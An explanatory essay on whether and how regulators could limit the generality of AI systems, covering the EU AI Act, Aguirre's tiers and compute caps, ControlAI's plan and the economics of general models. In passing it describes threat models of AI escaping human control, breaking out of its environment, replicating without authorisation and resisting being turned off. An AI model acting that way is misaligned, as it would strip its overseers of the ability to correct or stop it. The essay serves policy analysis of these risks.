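# Whether and how regulators could limit the generality of AI systems

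## What generality means in AI, and how it became a question for regulators

In artificial intelligence (AI), generality is the range of tasks that a system can do competently. A chatbot that translates letters, writes computer code and explains tax forms is far more general than a program that only plays chess. Regulators had little reason to think about generality until about 2020, because nearly every AI product on the market did one job, and the law could deal with that job. Some people who fear advanced AI now propose a generality limit, a legal rule that forbids or burdens AI whose range of competence exceeds a stated threshold but leaves powerful narrow systems alone. People disagree about whether such a rule makes sense, and much of the disagreement depends on distinctions that everyday talk of "powerful AI" blurs.

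### Breadth, difficulty and independence

Generality is distinct from capability, which is how difficult a task a system can complete in a given domain, and from autonomy, which is how far a system acts towards goals without a person directing each step. A real system can have a lot of one and very little of the others, though the three are easy to confuse.

Stockfish, a free chess engine, is highly capable but narrow. It can beat any human player, yet it cannot play draughts. Making it better at chess does not widen the range of tasks it can do. It also has little autonomy, since it takes a position, returns a move and stops.

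A self-driving taxi is autonomous but narrow. It carries a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel or approving each turn, but driving is its only job. Driving itself involves handling pedestrians, road signs and bad weather, which could be counted as separate tasks. How finely one divides work into tasks will therefore affect any formal measure of generality.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks because it takes in and produces text, which covers most of what people do at a desk. It does not necessarily do all of them well. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI did not set out to teach it chess, but it picked up the rudiments anyway, probably from accounts of games in its training text. It played badly and sometimes misplaced the pieces.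 Boine and Rolnick argue that no threshold of general capability can define general-purpose AI for legal purposes. The relevant measure is the range of uses, which tends to be wider in more capable systems, though the correlation is imperfect.

The term "general-purpose AI" can cause confusion. Some computer scientists have used it to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability at most tasks. In European law it covers much less capable systems, and GPT-4 easily qualifies. So people who want to stop AGI, which is hypothetical or at least disputed, may have quite different systems in mind from people who want to regulate general-purpose models, which are already on millions of phones.

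Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries whose definitions of AI many governments have borrowed, has worded its definition that way since 2019. A developer can also add autonomy to an existing model. In 2023 a language model could write out a seven-step plan but had no means of acting on it. AutoGPT, a free program from that year, fed the model's earlier answers back to it so that it would go on to the next step after finishing one. The model itself was no broader than before. Hobbyists tried such tools in 2023, and they have since become ordinary commercial products.

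### From one model per task to one model for many

The older way of building AI is to train a model for a particular task. To build a tool that screens job applicants, for example, a developer collects past applications, each labelled with its outcome, and adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) identifies a drawback of this approach, which is that every new task required a new labelled dataset and a new model. Even within the same task, a model could perform badly on data from a new source. One that detected brain tumours well on scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s developers learned to train a network on a large collection of images and then adjust it for a new task instead of starting from scratch. General-purpose models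 take that idea much further.

In outline, to pretrain a language model, the developer first gathers an enormous body of text, including books, websites and computer code. Software hides a word, and the network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), guesses what it is. The software compares the guess with the hidden word and adjusts the numbers so that the next guess in a similar spot will be slightly better. It repeats this billions upon billions of times. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies both the question and the answer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, consider this "self-supervision" perhaps the most distinctive feature of general-purpose AI.

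The network learns many skills because the blanks it fills are so varied. Filling a gap in a French sentence requires some knowledge of French, a gap in a court judgment some knowledge of law, and a gap in a record of a chess game some knowledge of chess. A network that does well on all of them has built up an internal representation of language that also works for tasks nobody trained it on, and a user can draw on it by typing a request. Wang and colleagues leave open whether that representation amounts to grasping meaning. The answer hardly matters for regulators, but it does matter that nobody listed the skills in advance. Developers regularly find abilities in their own models that they did not expect.

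Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, to change or sharpen what it does. Boine and Rolnick say that a developer could significantly improve GPT-4's chess play by retraining it on chess data. Another kind of fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into a polite assistant. The model produces several answers, people mark the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. Someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it, and that developer need not know what the model will later be fine-tuned for. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned for one prediction task, because it keeps its broad representation.

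All of this takes arithmetic, and the amount of arithmetic has become important in its own right. One arithmetic operation on a computer is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Each parameter costs about two operations per token to produce the guess and about four more to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, has 175 billion parameters and went through about 300 billion tokens in training, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Speed is a separate quantity, which engineers count in FLOP *per second*. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about ten years to train GPT-3, and a thousand such chips, running perfectly, would need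 less than four days. The total is the same either way.

Regulators like training compute because they can put a number on it. But it is only a proxy for the property they care about, and it does not measure the breadth of a model's abilities. A developer could use 10²³ FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather.

### The model and the system around it

People use "ChatGPT" to mean both a model and a system, which the law increasingly separates. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, or the arrangement of the network. The system is the model plus everything else that makes it a usable product, starting with an interface that handles inputs and outputs. It also includes instructions that the user never sees, filters that block certain answers, search tools and other models.

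A model and the system built on it can differ in breadth. An airline can use a very general model for customer service and instruct it to discuss only bookings, which makes the system fairly narrow. A system can also do more than its model. A chatbot that passes chess positions to Stockfish plays superb chess, however well or badly its language model plays alone. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) lays out the European rules as a grid, with model or system on one side and specific or general purpose on the other. A limit on generality would have to target one of these categories, and it is not obvious which.

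Sun and colleagues discuss two cases that show why the distinction between a model and the product built around it matters. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but the data may well have remained in the model's parameters, which changes to the service could not affect. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court found fault with the components they had built around the model and did not blame the model's developer.

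### Laws for things with a purpose

Generality became a legal problem in Brussels more or less by accident. European product safety law sets requirements according to a product's intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground, which must meet one technical standard for roads and another for dams. Consumer law also takes intended purpose into account. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it had been sold for, although most buyers would have had no case over its height.

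In the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, an AI system's intended purpose helped determine whether it counted as high-risk. Systems for sorting job applicants or scoring creditworthiness did. For high-risk systems, the intended purpose also governed how the provider had to test the product, how accurate it had to be and what data was suitable. This approach is sensible enough for a tool that does one job, but GPT-3, which had already been out for ten months, had no intended purpose.

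The provider of such a model could not have complied even if it wanted to. The draft put duties on the design stage, which assumes that a product's purpose is known before it is built. It also required training data that suited the people the system would be used on, and the provider of a general model does not know who they are. The obligations could not simply pass to the customer either, because a school or an ambulance service that put a general model to a high-risk use would have needed access to the training data, and often the skill to fine-tune the model as well. Yet general models could already do the kinds of tasks on the high-risk list. Researchers had got a large language model to reproduce the predictions of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

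In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should trigger no obligations, because such a system had no intended purpose. Anyone who used one in a high-risk setting would become its legal provider. In May 2022 the Council reversed itself and put most of the high-risk duties on the original provider, unless the provider's instructions excluded high-risk uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers could have escaped these duties by writing that exclusion into their terms. The final text kept some of the duties but, according to the Council's press release on its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), left how they would apply to a later legal act.

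The member states settled that text in late November 2022, a few days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament did not fix its own position until June 2023. Its version placed a separate set of duties on the providers of "foundation models", a term that researchers had introduced in 2021 for broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. General-purpose AI then became one of the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations, which ended that December after a 36-hour session. The compromise kept the old risk classes and added what *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes as a parallel track for general-purpose AI. The rules in that track have applied since August 2025. Under the Act, "significant generality" brings extra obligations but does not make a model illegal.

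In November 2023, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, by Anthony Aguirre, proposed that governments stop the development of superhuman general-purpose AI altogether. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The executive summary of his later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, places the danger in the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends powerful tools that lack the full combination. The idea has since reached the US Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar in September 2026, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains.

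### The positions and what divides them

Supporters of limiting generality argue that very general, very capable and autonomous systems would escape human control, and that narrower tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. Sceptics answer that such a limit cannot last, because one model that serves every customer is cheaper than many specialised ones, and companies and states will keep building it. Others would regulate particular uses, autonomy or specific dangerous capabilities instead of generality.

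The last group disagrees with some people who share its doubts about a ban. Wang and colleagues want rules to follow use cases and their effects, because drafting contracts and writing children's stories raise different worries, even when the same model does both. The Center for AI Policy, an American campaign group, thought that approach was reasonable while AI was narrow but inadequate once models became general, because general models can be misused in many fields at once and might evade control. It favoured a central regulator that would impose stricter requirements on more capable models.

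Much of the disagreement is about facts. A limit would sacrifice little if specialised systems still do the most valuable work better than general ones, but it would sacrifice a lot if general models have displaced them. The greater the loss, the greater the temptation to cheat. A limit needs a threshold, which requires a way to measure breadth and wording that a court can apply. It also matters whether a developer can make a broad model narrow, and whether it will stay narrow once someone else has the weights and some fine-tuning data. Finally, someone would have to enforce the rule in more than one country, at an expense people will accept.

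## The case for limiting generality

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes the most detailed case for limiting generality. It starts with the predictability of narrow AI, which Aguirre describes as resembling ordinary software in its range and behaviour. A top chess program plays moves that no human could foresee (otherwise someone could beat it), but it never does anything except play chess. A safety inspector can therefore test it on chess, but would have to guess what to test in a general model, which has no such fixed range.

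Aguirre does not think generality is dangerous by itself. A small language model can chat about anything and threatens nobody.

### Three properties that are worse together

Aguirre reads the initials AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. Only humans currently have a great deal of all three, and he thinks the combination explains why people are so effective. A machine with all three could do a whole job, including the planning and the undocumented parts, and its owner could make as many copies as the available chips could run. He therefore expects such systems to replace people, whereas more limited ones would help them. He also expects them to take over the work of improving AI and to escape human control, since he doubts that people can control something they can neither understand nor predict.

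Removing any one of the three properties makes a system safer, for a different reason. Without autonomy, a system answers questions and a person decides whether to act on the answers. Without generality, it may run unattended and outperform every expert at its task, but its failures stay within that task. A malfunctioning self-driving car may crash, but it will not empty a bank account. Without high intelligence, people can still follow what an autonomous general assistant is doing and correct it.

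Aguirre's argument concerns what the combination of properties would make possible. He does not measure how much the risk falls when one property is missing, and some systems that lack two of them are still dangerous. A narrow program that designs toxins, for example, could do terrible harm if the wrong person used it. Aguirre (2025) accepts this in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay, where he compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can kill, and AGI to a pet tiger, which also has ideas of its own. His argument is therefore most convincing on loss of control, which he considers the gravest risk, and much less convincing on misuse.

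### Liability, licences and caps

In *How to not build AGI*, the essay's policy chapter, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition and a practical way to check compliance, whereas management can work despite grey areas. He therefore proposes numerical caps on computation to stop superintelligence, and uses the three properties, which are much less precise, to decide who faces extra liability and who needs a licence.

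Liability comes first because it can be introduced quickly. A legislature would declare that creating or operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system is an "abnormally dangerous" activity, as American courts treat blasting with explosives. Liability would be strict, so a person harmed by the system would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so that person could collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

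A developer could return to ordinary liability, under which the victim usually has to prove fault, through any one of several safe harbours. They cover a system that is:

- small, with training compute and running speed at least ten times below the caps;
- weak, which means roughly below a human expert at its intended tasks;
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks for which its developer specifically designed and trained it;
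- passive, which means hardly able, even after modest modification, to take actions or finish complex tasks without direct human involvement;
- demonstrably safe, either by proof or because a risk analysis finds negligible expected harm.

A developer only has to supply credible compute figures to show that a system is small. For the other safe harbours, the developer writes a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, which an agency or an accredited auditor must approve. A self-driving car would qualify as narrow and stay under its existing rules. A general assistant that books flights and answers letters could qualify as weak. Judges could also halt work that plainly endangered the public.

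Aguirre hopes these terms would persuade companies not to build full AGI until they could make it controllable, since their own leaders would be at risk. He concedes that liability is the wrong long-run tool for large-scale dangers. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay.

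Licensing would take over as governments built up the agencies to run it. Aguirre's appendices sort systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have to a high degree.

| Tier | Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | One | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
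| 2 | Two | Registration with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove and other specifications |
| 4 | Any model above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, has the same tiers but stricter proof requirements at the top. A tier 3 system would need formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, including that it will never resist being turned off. The institute hopes that AI will soon write software that people can verify this way. Aguirre says that such proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until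 they work for more complex systems, the institute's tier 3 comes close to a ban. Aguirre says in the essay's acknowledgements that his views are his own, though compatible with the institute's official position.

Generality counts for only one point out of three. The Future of Life Institute puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in tier 1 because it excels at only one thing. GPT-3 is also in tier 1, because it was general but not very competent. A general system with superhuman knowledge that took no actions would be in tier 2, and its developer could sell it after passing the audits. Aguirre's scheme therefore burdens generality but doesn't forbid it. Its only outright ban, in tier 4, depends entirely on computation.

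Some AI systems now on the market probably belong in tier 3. In February 2025 the institute placed o3, an OpenAI model that could answer doctoral-level science questions, in tier 2, as intelligent and general but not autonomous. But a system counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out many-step tasks without significant oversight, and companies now sell general models that do this. Aguirre's definition of full AGI is far more demanding, requiring performance at or above the level of top experts on essentially every cognitive task. If a legislature copied his table into law, the law would therefore cover products already on the market as well as the systems he most wants to stop.

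### Where the caps come from

The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for operation. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the training cap would allow a run about fifty times as large.

The cap on speed is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, and a faster system would outpace the people supervising it. Reasoning models work through many drafts before they answer, which takes far more computation than simply writing out text. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a well-known test. A competent person solves one in perhaps 10 to 100 seconds, so a machine would need something like 10²⁰ FLOP per second to keep up.

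These estimates are very rough, and one of them looks wrong. Aguirre says the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations to produce a token. At about two operations per parameter, that would imply 280 trillion parameters, but he says elsewhere that models have up to trillions of parameters. The true figure is probably nearer 560 billion operations. If his estimate for o3 contains the same error, a system could run hundreds of times faster than a human and still be under the cap.

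Developers would try to keep their totals down, so Aguirre defines the total broadly. It includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation and the training of any other model that supplied some of the data. The count goes back to the last point where a person made a significant change. If a model is distilled from a larger one, meaning trained to imitate its outputs, its total therefore includes the larger model's training compute as well as its own. Without that rule, a company could lower its total by distilling a huge model into a small one. But the rule could also give a small program that only reads X-rays the total of the much larger model it learned from, and its developer would then have to claim a safe harbour on some other ground, most likely narrowness.

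Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He admits that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent dangerous AGI, and that better algorithms may force governments to lower it. He still supports a cap, mainly because advanced chips are scarce and come from a handful of companies. Under his proposal, the United States would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the cap. It would then reach an agreement with China and the other countries that make or use advanced chips, which a new agency would oversee.

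### What people would keep

Supporters say this programme is attractive because it gives up little. Aguirre calls what remains Tool AI, meaning AI that people can control to a degree that matches its power. It includes narrow systems of any strength, highly knowledgeable systems that only answer questions, and general systems at about human level. Most of today's chatbots would remain. Aguirre thinks society "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He argues that physics does not need an artificial physicist because human physicists would do more with better instruments, and that the same is true of medicine and chemistry.

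The Future of Life Institute goes further, saying that Tool AI could reliably deliver almost all the benefits people expect from AGI. It lists better cancer diagnosis, pandemic prevention and energy savings, and millions of lives saved on the roads each year. That last figure is impossible, since road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Preventing even a third of those deaths with a narrow technology would still save about 400,000 lives a year.

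Some jobs require breadth. For these, Aguirre proposes connecting several components, some of them AI and some ordinary software, so that the whole is general and capable while no single part comes near AGI and people can watch what passes between them. An earlier version of the idea appears in a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which described advanced AI as a collection of services, including the service of developing new services, rather than one all-purpose agent. The approach poses a difficulty for the three-property analysis. A composite that is highly general and highly capable lacks only autonomy, so its safety depends on people continuing to make the decisions, and every firm that uses it has a reason to let them make fewer.

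Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost". He replies that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a disaster would be permanent. This is persuasive if the wait is short. If it lasts for decades, a great many people will die of diseases that AGI might have cured, without ever enjoying those rewards. The argument then holds only if the probability of disaster is fairly high or future generations count heavily.

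Aguirre expects even Tool AI to bring fraud, deepfakes, manipulation and considerable unemployment. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models' weights, because anyone who has the weights can usually remove the safety measures. He is unsure whether society can manage all this.

### A ceiling on general intelligence

The campaign group ControlAI had backed a more drastic plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), five months before Aguirre's essay. It sets out policies meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, while countries build lasting institutions and scientists learn how to make AI controllable. The first phase has four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of its environment, or be unbounded in what it might do, and governments must limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that none reaches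 a superhuman level at general tasks.

That last condition applies only to systems that are both general and superhuman, so it would allow a mediocre general system or a superhuman specialised one. Unlike Aguirre's tiers, it does not depend on autonomy, so a superhuman general system would break the rule even if it were passive. In a briefing for governments, ControlAI proposes to turn national AI safety institutes into regulators of models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". The regulators would license developers and prohibit dangerous abilities such as unauthorised replication.

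Such conditions are hard to word. When Miotti and colleagues posted the plan on an internet forum, a reader objected that the ban on AIs improving other AIs was too onerous. They replied that the ban covered only "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. Another reader asked whether that definition also covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI, since developers find their weights by optimisation. If so, the ban would exempt ordinary software but very little modern AI.

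The simplest proposal comes from the entrepreneur Paras Chopra. *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, a short post on his blog Inverted Passion, recommends that governments score each new AI release for generality and ban the deployment of any that exceed a threshold. Chopra says psychologists already have validated measures of adult cognition, and that the 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* applies them to AI. Governments could use the same dimensions and revise the test every quarter. He compares the scheme to emission standards for car engines. AlphaFold would fall well below the threshold, he says, and where a problem needs general intelligence, "we do have humans to fill the generality gap".

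Chopra worries mostly about jobs and the concentration of wealth. A ban on deployment makes some sense for those concerns, because a model kept in a laboratory does not replace workers. The ban would do much less to prevent loss of control. Chopra would allow research into general intelligence, while Aguirre thinks it reckless to develop a system first and decide afterwards whether it is too dangerous. A company that has spent billions on a model is under enormous pressure to use it, and someone may steal or leak the model. A company could also use a banned model for its own research unless the law counted that as deployment.

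### The engineering argument for specialists

A person can favour narrow systems without believing that AI will ever escape human control. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that specialised systems are better engineering. They say the European AI Act gets this backwards by restricting some specialised models more than general ones, and they blame lobbying.

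The comparison is memorable, but it supports limiting generality less strongly than intended. One of the cited sources is an article of the French public health code, which entitles every doctor, in principle, to perform every act of diagnosis, prevention and treatment, but forbids doctors to go beyond their own knowledge, experience and equipment. The rule restricts what a generalist may do in a particular case without penalising breadth, so a lawmaker who followed it would regulate the uses of AI systems rather than their generality.

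El-Mhamdi and colleagues have four arguments for specialisation, and they are of very different strength.

The first argument comes from the security of machine learning. To hide any one person's data, the leading technique adds a little noise to every parameter during training, which degrades a model more when it has more parameters. Engineers look for malicious training data by looking for outliers, but with very many parameters even legitimate data is widely scattered, so malicious data is harder to detect. Longer inputs also give attackers more room to bypass a model's restrictions. These are arguments against large models, which are not necessarily general. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters. Their point about data does apply to generality, because a model with many uses needs many kinds of training text, much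 of it from dubious parts of the web, and sensitive or malicious material is harder to find in such a mixture.

Their argument from the design of complex systems is the best of the four. Engineers divide a large program into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test or replace one without changing the rest. SHA-256 is a function that only computes a short fingerprint of a file, so cryptographers have been able to study it for decades, and software everywhere relies on it. A module with a defined job also needs few permissions. A translation model does not need access to the webcam or the file system, and if somebody hacks it, the damage is limited to what it had permission to access.

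This is good practice, but it applies to the system more than to the model inside it, which may still be very general. Engineers cannot specify how that model will behave, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a language model which sends its own replies to email can spread a spam worm. But they concede that translation, email drafting and content recommendation are extremely hard to specify. A narrow model for drafting email would be just as hard to specify. For such tasks they recommend agreeing on a procedure for deciding what the system should do, as a constitution does for laws.

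The economic argument for specialisation is weak when applied to AI. It goes back to Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into eighteen operations raised output, and to David Ricardo's theory that countries gain by concentrating on what they do comparatively well. Part of Smith's gain came from saving the time workers lose in moving between tasks, and software loses very little. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reasonably dismiss boredom as an objection to specialised machines, since machines do not get bored, but they do not apply the same scepticism to the human reasons for specialising. As they point out, Ricardo's reasoning does extend to things other than people. It holds where capacity is scarce and using it for one purpose means giving up another. Chips are scarce, so his reasoning has some force for AI, but whether a chip does more good running a specialised model than a general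 one depends on how well each model performs and what it costs.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues draw their last argument from sociology. Émile Durkheim thought that the division of labour holds industrial societies together, because specialists depend on one another and form professional bodies that set standards. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with the company town, where one firm was employer, landlord, grocer and policeman and did several of these jobs badly. Their warning about concentrated power is reasonable, but competition law addresses that problem more directly than a limit on generality would. A single firm could sell a hundred narrow tools and dominate its customers just as thoroughly, and several competing firms could each sell a general model.

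They also admit that a tool adapted too closely to one setting may fail outside it, and that learning from pooled data can give better results than learning each task separately, though it takes more computation and is less secure. Overall, they make a good case for preferring specialised systems for jobs that someone can specify, but a much weaker one for restricting general systems by law.

### Proving that a system is narrow

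All these proposals require someone to decide how general a system is, and there is no settled way to do this. El-Mhamdi and colleagues try to find one. If a social network uses a language model to translate messages, the model's purpose could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and how general it seems depends on which description is used. They settle on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, using the functions it offers to other software as a guide. But a chatbot may offer a single function that takes in text and returns text, so counting functions would rank it among the most specialised products on the market. They acknowledge that some functions are more general than others, so regulators would still need a way to judge how general each function is.

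Aguirre's examples have a similar problem. He classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and dozens of video games, as strongly general. But DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so each trained copy is about as narrow as AlphaGo, which he calls narrow. He classes image generators as not general, although a single one can draw a floor plan, a cartoon or a forged receipt.

The safe harbour for narrow systems makes this a practical problem. Suppose a company fine-tunes a huge general model on tax questions and blocks everything else. The product does one job, but the underlying model can still write computer code if someone removes the block. Aguirre anticipates this for passive systems, which must stay passive "even under modest modification". For narrow systems, he asks for a fixed scope and for specific design and training, but doesn't say how hard it must be to widen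 the scope. A strict regulator would refuse the safe harbour to anything built on a general model, including many of the scientific and medical tools that Aguirre wants people to have. A lenient one would accept the tax product, and every general model could then be sold as a series of narrow products. It helps that the developer has to make the case, but the developer also has a large financial stake in the answer. Aguirre would have industry consortia help write the definitions, along with agencies and campaign groups.

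The difficulty of establishing whether a model is narrow matters less for liability, because a developer needs only one safe harbour. If its model is well below the compute caps, it can submit its compute figures instead of arguing that the model is narrow. Aguirre observes that some of the most capable narrow systems are well below the caps. The licensing tiers offer no such alternative. A highly capable system with little autonomy belongs in tier 1 if it is narrow and in tier 2 if it is general, whatever its size. Only tier 2 requires registration before training, so the developer must classify the system before there is a finished model to test.

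## The case that economic pressure favours general models

Companies will resist any legal limit on generality, however well drafted, if general models are the cheaper way to do most work. Sceptics often conflate two claims about this pressure. The modest claim is that, without legal limits, one general model will usually undercut a collection of specialised ones. The strong claim is that the same pressure will defeat any law. We can calculate when the modest claim holds because it depends on costs, but the strong claim also depends on how companies and governments behave.

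### One training cost, many uses

The economists John Panzar and Robert Willig gave the name "economies of scope" to the saving when one firm makes several products more cheaply than separate firms would. If C is the cost of production, and x and y are the quantities of two products, economies of scope exist when

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).

A farmer who sells both wool and mutton needs one flock of sheep, whereas separate wool and mutton farmers would need two. Panzar and Willig traced such savings to inputs that several products can share. A trained model is an extreme case, because answering a question about tax does not use up its ability to answer one about poetry.

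*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) divides the costs of a general model into a large fixed cost of training, a smaller cost for each fine-tuned version and a low cost for each query. It cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Once a developer has paid that, the same model needs only minor changes to plan a holiday or find errors in computer code.

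A specialised developer has to collect data and assemble a team for each new task, whereas a general model's customer often has the data already. Vipra and Korinek point out that a healthcare provider can fine-tune GPT-4 on its own treatment records, while OpenAI would have to buy such records to offer healthcare itself. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), general models often fall short in fields such as healthcare and law, but the organisations that hold the relevant data cannot afford to develop foundation models. That claim concerns models on the scale of GPT-4, which are far larger than a narrow tool requires, but a hospital would need to hire people with the right skills to train even a small model.

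Narrowing a general model is also much easier than broadening a narrow one. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) attributes this partly to cheap methods of fine-tuning such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. A company that wants to broaden a specialised model usually has to start again from a more general one. A company unsure what it will need in three years therefore has a reason to start with a general model, even if a specialised one would serve it slightly better today.

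Buying one general model can also be simpler than buying many specialised tools. A firm with thirty tools has thirty contracts, thirty security reviews and thirty sets of updates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that products can be worth more when they work together, and give Microsoft 365 as an example. But they also point out that when foreign hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email service in 2023, the breach potentially endangered all of its customers. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), experience with one family of models lowers the cost of adapting that family again, so switching becomes expensive. This would equally protect a specialised supplier if the firm had adopted its model first, but a general model gives the firm more opportunities to gain experience.

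Finally, general models tend to get each advance first. A developer that discovers a better training method will normally try it on its flagship general model, and every product built on that model improves at the next update. The maker of a specialised model has to learn of the method and retrain. But if someone publishes the weights of the new general model, the specialised developer can fine-tune them and catch up quickly.

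### Learning from several domains at once

Those savings would exist even if learning French didn't help a model with law. But skills learned in one domain often do help in another, because the domains share structure. Spanish and Portuguese have similar grammar, so a translation model that has seen millions of Spanish sentences needs fewer Portuguese ones. However, unrelated domains can compete for the same parameters, which makes the model worse at each. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) reported both effects in a Google model trained on about a hundred languages. Translation quality rose a great deal for languages with little data, and fell somewhat for those with plenty until the researchers made the model larger.

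That result suggests that transfer helps most where data is scarce and the model is large. It gives much less reason to expect a general model to outperform a specialised one in a field such as protein structure, where specialists have a large and unusual dataset.

A theorem in statistics seems to favour pooling even between domains that have nothing in common. Suppose a statistician measures p unrelated quantities once each, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected squared errors then add up to p. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that, for three or more quantities, a better method exists. He and Willard James later gave a simple one, which multiplies every measurement by

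1 − (p − 2) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₚ²),

where the x's are the measurements. The total expected error is now lower whatever the true values are. For a hundred quantities whose true values are all zero, it drops from 100 to 2. If the true values are a long way from zero, the multiplier is close to 1 and the gain almost disappears.

This is Stein's paradox, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a very compelling argument for generality. Their example is recommendation systems, which predict one user's tastes much better by drawing on the preferences of similar users. But the theorem doesn't account for two drawbacks of pooling that they identify, extra computation and weaker security. Fake accounts, for example, have gained enormous influence over what recommendation systems show people online.

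They do not mention a limit that matters more to a buyer. The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but the estimate of any one quantity can get worse, especially if that quantity is unlike the others. A hospital that only wants to read X-rays does not care about the average error over a hundred tasks. The theorem also does not require anyone to sell a general product, since a company could train on pooled data and then distil the result into a hundred narrow models.

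### A worked example

Let F be the cost of training a general model and S the cost of training each specialised one. There are N uses, and adapting the general model to one of them costs a. The models run Q tasks in total, at a running cost per task of g for the general model and s for a specialised one. The totals are

general: F + N·a + Q·g

specialised: N·S + Q·s

In an invented example with 100 uses, training the general model costs $1 billion and adapting it costs $1 million per use, while each specialised model costs $20 million. The general approach therefore costs $1.1 billion upfront and the specialised one $2 billion. Because the general model is bigger, each task costs a tenth of a cent more to run on it. At that rate, the extra running costs would equal the $900 million upfront saving after 900 billion tasks, and the general model is cheaper for society below that number. If each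 use involved a million tasks a day, reaching it would take almost 25 years.

With 52 or fewer uses, the general model costs more from the outset, because the $1 billion is spread over too few of them.

A single buyer faces different costs, because somebody else has already spent the $1 billion. Adapting the general model costs the buyer $1 million, while building its own model costs $20 million, and the general model is cheaper overall for a buyer that runs fewer than 19 billion tasks. Running that many would take 52 years at a million tasks a day. If all 100 buyers were the same size, they would keep choosing the general model until they had run 1,900 billion tasks between them, long after specialised models had become cheaper for society.

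The gap closes if the developer recovers its costs by charging each buyer $10 million, which lowers the buyer's limit to 9 billion tasks. Competition makes this hard because once several developers have trained similar models, each can gain customers by cutting its price towards the running cost. Competition also duplicates training. If two developers each spend $1 billion, the general approach costs $2.1 billion before the first task, and society would have done better with specialists, provided they did not also duplicate one another's work.

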